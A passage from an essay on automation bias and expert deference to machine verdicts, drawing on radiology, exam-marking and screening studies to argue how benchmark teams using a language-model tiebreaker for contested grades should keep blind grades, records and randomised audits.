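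The set also included mammograms from 14 healthy women that the AI had flagged by mistake. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI, up from 21% without it, even though following the AI would have meant recalling more of them for tests. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie, 2026) describes a case that may help explain this. The AI had marked three spots on a normal mammogram but gave them suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

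Another explanation is that the readers became less inclined to recall anyone in the second round. They would then catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy women, whatever the AI displayed. As with EduPanel, no group did the second round unaided. The eye-tracking data are somewhat inconsistent with this explanation. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that readers changed how they searched the images only when the AI was wrong. Hall also lists the study's limits, including the readers' lack of experience with AI and the use of a single company's software.

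*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found the same trade-off when radiologists worked in pairs. The radiologists did double reading followed by a consensus discussion, much as two experts might grade an answer and then talk through their dispute. They too worked first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. With the AI, they missed 23 more of 379 cancers but correctly cleared 71 more of 379 healthy women. So a discussion between two experts doesn't necessarily cancel out the influence of a machine that both have consulted.

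Experience seems to protect readers better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, down from 19 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without it. The groups were tiny, but the result fits Taib and colleagues' finding that experienced readers can dismiss a false alarm and still miss a cancer that the AI has left unmarked.

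For a model judge, the equivalent risk is a verdict that reports no problems. An expert can check a claimed error against the text, but to check a verdict of no problems she has to search the whole answer again. EduPanel's results don't support this concern, since raters caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. With only 26 planted errors, that difference is weak evidence either way.

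### When good advice goes unused

Experts can also get too little from a machine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some physicians access to a language model and had the rest use conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, reports that among the trial's 50 physicians, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who didn't have it.

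Those physicians would have done much better if they had deferred to the model. They may have rejected good advice, asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did, or both.

A more structured process produced a larger benefit. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with either conventional resources or a custom AI system. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

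Seeing the machine's opinion first evidently did no harm on average here. This is compatible with Agudo and colleagues' results, because an anchor helps when it is usually correct. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists also detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. Researchers who report large harms deliberately include many wrong suggestions in their experiments. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. Such experiments measure what happens when the machine is wrong, but a team also needs to know how often it is wrong.

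Deference in the laboratory may not carry over to everyday work either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot helped prepare real consultations. The researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. But physicians and a chatbot that reach the same conclusions independently would also produce similar notes, and the test could miss a small amount of deference.

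### What this means for contested grades

Radiology studies provide fairly strong evidence that wrong machine output can lower experts' accuracy. The low revision rate in EduPanel and the dismissed false alarms are evidence that experts also resist such output. The large rise in a model's measured score that Schroeder and colleagues found has been shown only with crowd workers. EduPanel's adjudicated scores point in the same direction for a more qualified adjudicator, but one researcher set all of them. None of these experiments involved lawyers or professional examiners.

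The experimenters also avoided contested items. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors where the raters had no clear consensus, and Agudo and colleagues removed ambiguous testimonies from their second experiment. This was reasonable, because nobody can count errors without knowing the right answer. But the 44% catch rate therefore comes from errors that raters could verify from the video, and a team shouldn't expect its experts to do as well on the items they dispute.

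I expect deference to be stronger on contested items, and Agudo and colleagues also thought that more ambiguous cases would have produced more compliance. An expert who is torn between "met" and "not met" has little reason to reject a model's confident verdict. If both grades are defensible, deferring to the model does not lower accuracy, so an accuracy measure would miss the loss of Dr B's objection.

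### Learning or conformity

Experts can become more consistent through learning, when the model points to evidence and they correct their mistakes, or through conformity, when they move towards the same verdict because they have all seen it. Many teams treat rising agreement as a sign that their labels have become more reliable. Dong and colleagues describe the rise in alpha from 0.38 to 0.50 as independent evidence that EduPanel helps experts grade more consistently.

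A simple model shows why agreement can't separate the two. Suppose a pass/fail item is so hard that two experts might as well toss coins. They agree half the time. Now both see the same model verdict, and each independently adopts it with probability d or otherwise tosses a coin. If the model is right with probability t, then

agreement = d² + (1 − d²)/2 = (1 + d²)/2

expert accuracy = dt + (1 − d)/2

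If each expert adopts the verdict half the time, agreement rises from 50% to 62.5%. If the model's verdicts are evenly divided between pass and fail, kappa rises from 0 to 0.25. The effect on accuracy depends on the model:

| Model accuracy (t) | Expert agreement | Expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62.5% | 65% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 35% |

The experts look equally consistent in all three rows. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about crowd workers. When several people have seen the same suggestions, a team can treat their agreement as a sign of quality only if it has reason to believe the suggestions are better than the people's own judgements.

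Asking people why they changed their minds can help separate learning from conformity. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave reasons for revising their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, their explanations were split fairly evenly among an overlooked finding, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Both learning and conformity seem to occur, sometimes in the same group of readers. These are self-reports, though, and people don't always know what influenced them.

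Experiments could separate the two more reliably. One group of experts would re-grade unaided, to measure the effect of a second look. Others would see either correct or deliberately wrong verdicts. In *Trust or Verify?* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues planned this comparison for physicians who use ChatGPT. Another group would see the model's evidence without its grade. In the meiosis example, they would read that the video places DNA replication in Prophase I, and could look it up. If they corrected their grades as often as experts who also saw the model's grade, the evidence alone would have been enough to persuade them.

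## What examinations and medical screening show about machine second graders

In most experiments on deference, the answers did not affect any student's mark or patient's treatment. Examination boards and breast-screening programmes have long had two people grade the same work. Some now use software in place of one of them, and have had to decide what happens when the two grades differ.

### How ETS uses a machine score

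ETS is the US organisation behind the GRE, a test that many graduate schools use for admissions. It has a program called e-rater that scores essays automatically. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe a rule for combining e-rater with human readers, known as the check-score model:

1. One person scores the essay, and so does e-rater.
2. If the two scores are not discrepant, the person's score stands.
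3. If they are discrepant, a second person reads the essay, and the result is the average of the two human scores.

In an invented example, the first reader gives an essay 3 out of 6 and e-rater gives it 5, which we assume is a large enough gap to count as a discrepancy. A second reader gives it 4, so the final score is 3.5, the average of the two readers' scores without e-rater's 5. If the second reader had also given it 3, the final score would have been 3, no matter how far e-rater's score was from that.

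The machine still has some influence, because it determines which essays get a second reader. If e-rater had given this essay a 3, nobody would have looked at it again and the student would have lost half a point. But e-rater can change a score only by triggering a second human reading, and only if that reader disagrees with the first.

Under the ETS rule, another person settles a dispute between a person and the machine, whereas a model with the casting vote settles disputes between two people.

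The ETS rule also limits the damage a bad machine can do. Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, introduced a bias to simulate training e-rater on a less able group of test takers. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%. Agreement between the overall writing scores also rose, probably because more essays get a second human reading when machine and human scores differ more often. The bias increased ETS's reading time instead of distorting the scores directly. If the machine had a casting vote, a similar bias would directly affect the contested grades.

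Like discrepant analysis, the rule can't catch errors that the person and the machine share, such as both rewarding an essay for its length.

ETS researchers Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) also made an empirical case for giving the machine more weight on the GRE through "contributory scoring", which combines human and machine scores. If the two counted equally, a human 4 and a machine 5 would produce 4.5, and the machine would affect scores that nobody disputed. This may well make scores more reliable, but any error in the machine's score would then count directly toward the student's result, which it would not if the machine were used only to check human scores.

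### Ofqual's position

Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England, told all exam providers in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that the rules require a human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI marking might also be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain, which would be unfair to students. The requirement for human judgement would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the exam provider Gateway Qualifications, quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

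Ofqual's position hasn't softened much since. In January, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It updated its policy in July, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. In a speech prepared that month, Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, accepted that AI can cut costs and increase accuracy in the qualifications system, but added that "we must remain in charge" (Dyson, 2026, *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

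Ofqual views machines that check human marks differently. Bauckham told MPs that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson describes systems that generate marks to monitor human markers, who remain the primary markers. She says Ofqual is particularly supportive of work on quality assurance. So a machine second marker like the one in the check-score model fits the regulator's thinking fairly well, although each exam provider would still need evidence that it works for the specific qualification.

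It is less clear whether the prohibition covers a model that breaks ties between two examiners. The model isn't the sole marker, because two people have marked the work, but no person has decided whose mark should count, and that determines the student's result. Williamson extends the prohibition to AI as a "primary marker" and calls the type and degree of human involvement needed for accountability "a key regulatory question". The use of a model as a tiebreaker seems to be part of that open question.

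Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking under the right conditions, and says that the aim of using AI might be to improve on human marks rather than reproduce them. But she argues that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes exams. She also warns that agreement with human marks isn't enough to show that a system measures what the exam is supposed to measure.

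Appeals are a further difficulty. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports Bauckham's view that students should be able to ask why they received a mark. Students in England can currently challenge a decision and ask for a second human review. He said this system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. One likely reason is that no person would have judged the work before the review.

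### How people found two scoring failures

In 2025, Massachusetts scored about 1,400 essays from the MCAS, the state's school tests, incorrectly because of a technical fault in its AI grading. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the system learns from essays that people have scored, and people then rescore 10% of the essays as a check.

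The state sends preliminary results to school districts and gives them time to report anything that looks wrong. In mid-July, a teacher at a primary school in Lowell noticed scores that didn't fit the students' essays. An assistant superintendent re-rated three of them. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The state's testing contractor investigated and rescored the affected essays, and random batches of other essays were also checked again. The state had resolved the fault by early August.

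The article doesn't explain why the 10% check didn't catch the fault first, but the reason may be that so few essays were affected. The state scored about 750,000 essays, and the faulty ones made up 0.19%. A random check of 75,000 would have included about 140 of them. Even if a human had disagreed with the machine on every one, overall agreement would have fallen by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Somebody watching the average probably wouldn't have noticed, but might have found the fault quickly by reading the essays with the largest gaps between human and machine scores.

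The teacher had both the essay and its score, knew the student's work, and could complain before the deadline for changing the result. If any of these had been missing, the score might have stayed at zero.

An older kind of automation, which used no machine learning, went wrong for much longer. IELTS is an English test that people take for visas and university admission, and a computer marked its on-screen listening and reading papers against answers that experts had written. Between August 2023 and September 2025, the system marked 93,865 responses incorrectly, and 62,794 people received wrong results for those papers, according to Ofqual, which fined Cambridge English £875,000. Camden (2026), in *Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder*, reports that answer keys sometimes got out of order as data moved between systems, and that the marking system sometimes rejected correct answers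 containing accented letters.

Cambridge English discovered the errors only when it updated its error-monitoring software, and it then corrected the results. Nearly all the changes to overall scores were half a point on a nine-point scale, which a candidate could easily attribute to a bad day. Of the 21,717 people whose overall score changed, 1,115 had been given too high a score and had little reason to complain.

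These cases show that an answer key written by experts doesn't keep experts in control if nobody checks how the machine applies it. A model tiebreaker could have the same kind of fault. If a formatting error made it return "not met" whenever an answer contained a table, the contested grades would all look properly settled. The cases don't show that machines mark worse than people, since the Massachusetts fault affected about one essay in 500 and human markers make plenty of mistakes too.

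### Double reading and arbitration

In many breast-screening programmes, two readers examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. The procedure for a contested grade is similar, but a wrong decision in screening may leave a cancer untreated or send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

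MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, used software to give each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the software's assessment, but they decided whom to recall. This approach found more cancers than standard double reading, with far less reading work. Later follow-up found no increase in cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which are often cancers that screening missed.

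MASAI is strong evidence that a machine can take over some of the second reader's work without worse results for patients. It doesn't show that a machine should have the casting vote, because the software didn't settle disputes between radiologists. Its score helped determine whether a second radiologist read the mammogram, much as e-rater's score determines whether a second person grades an essay under the check-score model. When the score was low, only one radiologist read the mammogram, so there was no second reader to catch a cancer that the first one missed.

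In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and the software each assessed the same mammograms. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as suspicious, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. Because all three had read every mammogram, the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women. One radiologist with the software found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did.

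That result depends on the discussion. A machine second reader that flags too many healthy women does limited harm if people discuss its flags before anyone is recalled, but without that discussion it would lead to many more unnecessary tests.

### Cases that only the software flagged

ScreenTrustCAD also shows what experts do when only a machine flags a case. The radiologists in the discussion recalled a smaller share of the women only the software had flagged than of those only one radiologist had flagged. But among the women they recalled, cancer was more common in the group flagged by the software.

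The panels may have wrongly discounted a machine that was right, which would be the opposite of the automation bias that radiologists showed in the laboratory. But two colleagues had already judged these mammograms normal, so siding with the software meant overruling both of them.

But the comparison does not settle whether the panel chose well. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the software alone flags 100 women, and the panel recalls the 10 who look most suspicious and finds 2 cancers. That is a high yield, one in five. The panel may have chosen well, leaving no cancers among the other 90, or the software's flags may be good in general and the panel may have dismissed several more cancers. A strict panel will have a high yield in either case. To find out which happened, researchers have to follow the 90 women who were not recalled and count the cancers that appear later.

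Screening programmes can, at least in principle, check whether an expert was right to overrule a model or defer to it, because a missed cancer is usually discovered eventually. In most evaluations of AI outputs, no later event reveals that an expert wrongly overruled the model or wrongly deferred to it.

The finding suggests that experts will not always follow the machine, despite worries that they will. People who have already formed a view, and whose colleagues agree with them, may give too little weight to a single machine that disagrees.

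### Whether experts lose their skill

Keeping the final decision with experts is less useful if they gradually get worse at the task. Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise among the risks of AI marking, since people who mark less get less practice. The best-known evidence of lost expertise comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can highlight suspected growths on the screen during the procedure.

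Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without this software at Polish centres, before and after the centres began using it routinely. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of these examinations after the centres introduced the software. The doctors were experienced, so the decline can't be attributed to trainees who had never learned the skill.

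If the doctors had come to rely on the software to point out adenomas, they might have searched less carefully when it was off. But this was an observational comparison of two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A group of similar centres that never adopted the software would have helped to rule out such explanations. The study also can't show whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort. These problems have different remedies, since a doctor who has only stopped concentrating could recover in a day.

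The loss could be smaller in grading than in colonoscopy. Spotting a growth on a moving image depends on sustained visual attention, while deciding whether "see a doctor if the pain persists" meets a criterion depends on medical knowledge, which physicians keep using in their other work. But the loss could also be larger, because a model tiebreaker takes over the hardest cases. Physicians who grade blind would still practise on every item, but not on resolving disagreements, and a panel that hasn't argued about a criterion for two years may be poorly prepared to overrule the model that has been interpreting it. This is speculation, and no study has yet measured such a loss in people who grade AI outputs.

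### What carries over to grading AI outputs

A team could adapt the ETS rule to pass/fail grades by replacing its averaging step. Dr A grades an answer and a model grades it blind. If they differ, Dr B also grades it blind. If Dr A and Dr B disagree, their grades can't be averaged, so either a third physician decides or the team records the split.

The rule has a price, which the 911 items from the Japanese medical benchmark can illustrate. The two physicians there disagreed on 24.4% of the items. Suppose again that the model gives the physicians' grade on 90% of the items where they would agree, and that it sides with Dr A on half of the contested ones. The model then sends this share of the items to Dr B:

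0.756 × 0.10 + 0.244 × 0.50 ≈ 19.8%

Dr B reviews 180 items instead of 911. But on about 111 items, half of the contested ones, the model agrees with Dr A, so Dr B never sees the answer.

| | Two physicians, model breaks ties | One physician, model checks |
|---|---|---|
| Physician grades needed at first | 1,822 | 1,091 |
| Disputes between physicians that come to light | 222 | 111 |
| Disputes that the model settles openly | 222 | 0 |
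| Disputes that never surface | 0 | 111 |

In the headache case, if the model had marked the criterion as met, Dr B would never have raised the objection about emergency signs. The check-score model protects experts from being outvoted, but it also means fewer experts give a judgment, so it suits projects whose main problem is careless mistakes. Where competent physicians disagree about the standard itself, two blind human grades are worth the extra work.

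The screening results apply less well to rubric grading than the rules do. The trials could show that a radiologist with software does as well as two radiologists because biopsies and later diagnoses revealed who had cancer. Most rubric criteria have no such outcome to check grades against, so a trial like ScreenTrustCAD would show only how often each pair of graders agreed with a third opinion.

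Grading chatbot answers is more like marking essays than like medical screening, because neither essays nor chatbot answers have a test like a biopsy to confirm the right grade. Examinations partly make up for this by letting the people affected appeal. A chatbot has no teacher who knows its usual work, though its developer might play that part by challenging grades that lower its score. The developer has no reason to challenge a grade that was too generous, just as few IELTS candidates would have queried a score that was too high. Appeals from developers alone would therefore correct the harsh mistakes, leave the lenient ones in place and slowly push scores up.

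Williamson expects AI marking to be more viable when similar candidates repeatedly get the same kind of task, because it is then feasible for an exam provider to gather evidence for that particular use. Mammogram screening is an extreme case of such repetition. A benchmark like HealthBench has different criteria for different conversations, so evidence that a model settles disputes well on one criterion may be little help in predicting how well it does on another.

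## Records and audit samples that keep disputes visible

If evidence about one criterion is a poor guide to the next, each team has to check its own tiebreaker, which it can do only if it has kept the original grades.

### What a single stored label hides

For *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots support people in crisis, three raters marked each criterion as met or not met, and the majority decided. They were unanimous on 75.0% of 2,908 judgments and split 2–1 on the other 726. The team published that count. If it had released only the majority labels, readers could not tell a 2–1 vote from a 3–0 vote, calculate kappa, or find the 726 disputed judgments to review them.

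When one of the voters is a model, even the vote count isn't enough. Suppose again that a model casts the third vote on the 911 items from Hisada and colleagues, and that it gives the physicians' grade on 90% of the items where they agree:

| Vote | Who lost the vote | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | Nobody | 620 |
| 2–1 | The model | 69 |
| 2–1 | A physician | 222 |

Of the 291 split votes, two physicians overruled a model on 69, and a model overruled a physician on 222. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the vote counts alone and also needs to know who gave which grade.

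### A record for each contested grade

The entries below are invented. They continue the headache case, with one change: Dr B gives way.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and criterion | Answer 417; "Tells the user when to seek urgent care"; rubric version 3 |
| First blind grade | Dr A, 4 May, 10:12: met. "Tells him to see a doctor if the pain persists." Had seen only the answer and the rubric |
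| Second blind grade | Dr B, 4 May, 15:40: not met. "No emergency signs, such as sudden onset." Had seen only the answer and the rubric |
| Model verdict | 5 May, 09:00: met. Exact model version, full prompt, settings and raw output on file. The prompt contained neither physician's grade |
| Later exposure | 6 May, 11:05: both physicians saw the model's verdict and reason |
| Revisions | 6 May, 11:06: Dr B changed to "met". "Fine, I can live with that." |
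| Closed by | Dr C, 8 May, after reading both blind grades and the revision |
| Status | Unresolved. The criterion doesn't settle whether an answer must name emergency signs |
| Released label | Both blind grades, and no single label |

By 11:06 on 6 May, both physicians and the model had graded the answer "met", so a dataset of final grades would show unanimous agreement. The record lets Dr C see that Dr B changed her grade within a minute of seeing the model's verdict and cited nothing from the answer.

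Published projects already keep many of these fields. *BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark of contradictions between biomedical abstracts, includes the annotators' IDs, the passages they relied on, adjudication notes, raw model outputs and run settings. *VIDS* (2026), a proposed standard for medical image datasets, adds credentials, the annotation tool and its version, minutes spent, and the outcome of any review. It deliberately requires only an annotator's name or ID and either a date or a tool, on the reasoning that even a nearly empty record lets a reader see what is missing and ask for it. The crucial field for checking whether experts deferred to the model is what each person had seen before grading. VIDS covers part of this by marking an annotation as manual, semi-automated or automated.

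The "unresolved" status needs care. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes keeping the original annotations beside the adjudicated result and giving irreducibly ambiguous items a set of labels or an explicit "ambiguous" state, "not a fabricated single value". The project would then report the share of such items. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, annotators could abstain, and the team dropped any question on which both annotators, or the senior haematologist, abstained. Nobody had to invent an answer, but the results exclude the dropped questions.

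The share of unresolved items also depends on the voting rule. *Tokengeist* (2026), which is about tracing which earlier turns of a conversation a reply depends on, used models to produce its reference annotations. A single pair of annotators left 328 of 3,960 items unresolved (8.3%). With three annotators, at least one pair agreed on all but 44 (1.1%). Adding the third annotator removed most disputes from the count without showing that the majority was right, so a team should publish the voting rule alongside the share of unresolved items.

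### Hold, absorb and novel

A log of revisions is more useful if someone sorts the revisions by type. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), four models and one human annotator labeled 40 public comments on a US food-aid rule. In the first round, each wrote a label in its own words, with a supporting quotation, and the annotator saw no model output. In the second round, the annotator saw the models' labels and could keep the first label, adopt one of theirs or write a new one, with a sentence or two of justification. The models also saw one another's first labels and could revise their own.

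Najera and colleagues then put each second-round label into one of three classes:

- **Hold:** it means the same as the labeller's own first label.
- **Absorb:** it means the same as another labeller's first label, but not the labeller's own.
- **Novel:** it matches neither.

The annotator held 19 labels, absorbed 12 and wrote 9 novel ones. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each held 31, absorbed 9 and produced nothing novel.

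An absorbed label is reason to suspect deference but doesn't prove it, since the other labeller may have pointed out something real. A novel label can also owe a lot to the models. In one case, the annotator had labelled a comment as being about the health of less affluent people. After reading a quotation that a model had picked out, the annotator realised this was too narrow and changed the label to the health of the whole population, which no model had used. Reviewers can understand such cases by reading the written justifications.

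With pass/fail grades, there is no third option that could count as novel. If Dr B's blind grade differs from the model's verdict, she either holds her own grade or absorbs the model's. A team can treat absorbed grades as possible deference when she cites neither a passage nor a rule for the change. With points, the log can also record partial absorption. In the earlier example, the move from 3 to 5 after a model gave 8 covers 40% of the distance. As in experiments on deference, the team also needs a comparison group that re-grades without seeing the model's verdict.

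The original counts are less reliable than they look because they come from one annotator. They also depend on software to match differently worded labels that mean the same thing, a step pass/fail grades don't need. Automatic clustering classed 20 of Llama's 40 second-round labels as novel, while the main results give 12, apparently because the researchers merged some clusters by hand.

### Enforced blindness

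A record that a grader "had seen only the answer and the rubric" is more trustworthy if the software prevented the grader from seeing anything else. The annotation tool Potato has a mode for comparing model judges with people. According to its *Judge Calibration* guide, the models label the data first, and the software stores their labels separately and never shows them on the annotation screen. People then grade a random or stratified sample. Another Potato mode, Judge Alignment, shows the model's suggestions inline, so a team has to record which mode it used.

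Potato's example configuration assigns one human rater to each item, so it cannot show disagreement between raters. A team that wants to see disputes needs at least two raters per item. The quick-start command also runs the server in a debug mode that turns off the access key for the administrator's pages.

Adjudicators can work with masked labels even when they need to see the candidates. In its final adjudication step, the Tokengeist team labeled four candidate annotations A to D, shuffled them for each item, and kept a hidden record of which letter belonged to which annotator. Like the masked labels in *Peerify*, this hides who gave an answer but doesn't prevent anchoring.

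### What to publish

A project that uses a model tiebreaker should publish at least these figures:

- the disagreement rate between blind experts, for each criterion or topic as well as overall
- the model-settled share
- the number of unresolved items and the rule that left them unresolved
- the tested system's score with and without the model-settled items
- the judge's accuracy on labels that it did not settle

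Measured agreement can change when it is broken down by topic. In DistressBench, human kappa was 0.640 over all judgments pooled but only 0.434 when averaged across the rubric's dimensions. Much of that gap comes from dimensions on which nearly every answer got the same grade.

Scores with and without the model-settled items can be close together and still both be too high. Suppose the two physicians agree that a system passes 454 of their 689 agreed items, and the model passes 155 of the 222 contested ones. The score is 66.9% with the model's verdicts and 65.9% without the contested items. If experts would have passed only 111 of the contested items, the true score is 62.0%. Leaving those items out raises the score because they were harder. It is safer to also report the range from failing every contested item to passing every one, which here is 49.8% to 74.2%. This range is very wide, and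 an audit is needed to narrow it.

### Drawing the audit sample

In an audit, experts re-grade a sample of items blind. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, annotators checked 450 answers that a model had already judged. They saw the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the judge's score or reasons. *LongDS-Bench* reports that the judge accepted 22 wrong answers and rejected 9 right ones. These two counts are more useful than an agreement rate because readers can work out from them that the judge inflated scores by a net 13 answers, or 2.9 percentage points.

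Some teams audit a fixed percentage of outputs. For *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbot answers, people reviewed 198 of one model's outputs, or 5%. A 5% random sample of the 911 items would contain about 46, of which only about 11 would be contested. If auditors reversed 5 of those 11, the true reversal rate among contested items could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 77%.

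It is better to draw separate samples from the contested and agreed items, then shuffle them together so that auditors can't tell which is which. For example, a team could draw 100 of the 222 contested items and 60 of the 689 agreed ones.

The auditors might reverse none of the 60 agreed labels they check. If 5% of all the agreed labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in that sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 5%, so as many as 34 of the 689 labels could still be wrong.

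On the contested items, say they reverse 30 of 100. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 9.0 points

That formula assumes an almost unlimited supply of items. The team has already checked 100 out of 222, so it can shrink the margin:

9.0 × √((222 − 100) / (222 − 1)) ≈ 6.7 points

The reversal rate is then between about 23% and 37%, so experts would overturn between 52 and 81 of the model's verdicts. By the earlier formula, the judge's measured accuracy is about 7.3 points too high.

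The two samples can't simply be pooled, because contested items are heavily over-represented in the combined total. The auditors reversed 30 of 160 items, or 19%, but weighting each sample by its real share of labels gives an estimated reversal rate of about 7% across all labels (0.244 × 30% + 0.756 × 0%).

The audit includes items the graders agreed on in order to catch shared mistakes, in line with the FDA's advice on medical tests. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of facts missing from AI-written clinical notes, a clinician blindly re-graded the importance of 20 facts that two models had graded. The clinician matched the final grade on 7 of the 8 facts where the models had split, but on only 7 of the 12 where they had agreed. An audit of only the splits would have missed five of the six differences, though 20 facts are far too few to establish a pattern, and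 these graders were models rather than physicians.

A single auditor can also be wrong. The audit plan for *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of people working with AI agents, has two reviewers label each sampled item independently and a third settle their disagreements. The plan treats judge outputs as "auditable measurements rather than opaque ground truth".

### Correcting a score from the audit

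The correction mentioned earlier, which adjusts a score by the average gap between the model's grades and the experts', is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its basic form, which for contested items amounts to

corrected pass rate = model's pass rate − average of (model's grade − auditor's grade)

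Each grade counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the average covers only the audited items. (Chen and colleagues calculate the first term from the unaudited items; with a random audit, using all the items estimates the same thing.)

Suppose that of the 30 reversals, auditors changed 22 passes to fails and 8 fails to passes. The model's pass rate on contested items was then 14 points too high, and correcting it lowers the rate from 70% to 56%. Contested items make up 24.4% of the total, so the system's score falls by 3.4 points, from 66.9% to 63.5%, with a sampling error of about 1.9 points either way. Auditing 100 items has narrowed the range from 24 points to less than 4.

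The correction works even with a poor judge, but only if the audited items are a random sample. If auditors choose items that look suspicious, the average difference will be too large. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a related method that lets a team keep checking its results and stop once they are precise enough. In simulations, it stayed valid when the judges were biased, when their errors were strongly correlated, and when they all failed together on about 8% of items. Its validity came from the randomised audits, so bad judges only made it less efficient.

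Auditors' grades also have to be what the score is meant to measure, and there must be enough of them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software that does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels. That is the minimum for running the calculation and shouldn't be a target. Arawjo also found that the correction is needed even when agreement is high. For many agreement measures on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was greatest when people and the judge agreed almost perfectly.

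Each system needs its own audit, because a judge's error rates can differ between systems. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that allows for differences between the audited and unaudited answers, under an assumption about how the judge behaves. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one judge could barely tell right biology answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them (Youden's J of 0.09), but did much better with answers from Qwen 2.5 (0.38). J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Reusing one set of error rates across systems produced a confident result that ranked the worse system higher.

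The reason is that the reusable correction divides the gap between two raw scores by J. If the judge wrongly puts system B ahead by 2 points and J is 0.3, the correction widens that mistaken lead to 6.7 points.

### How many human reviews are enough

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many reviews a team needs in advance. The team first decides how many human-graded items, n*, it would want if it had no model. It then has a model rate N items and people review a random n of them. If R² is the squared correlation between the model's ratings and people's, rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

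n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

For a target of 200 and an R² of 0.70, a team with 2,000 model ratings needs 65 human reviews. If it can collect 100 reviews, 400 model ratings are enough. Adding model ratings has diminishing returns because the number of human reviews, n, can never fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

The share of human reviews that the model's ratings can replace depends on R², which may be very small on contested items. In the earlier example, where the model matched the senior expert on 55% of contested items, the invented counts give an R² of about 0.01, so the model's ratings would replace about one human review in a hundred. If a team measures R² over all items and uses it to plan an audit of the contested ones, the audit will be far too small.

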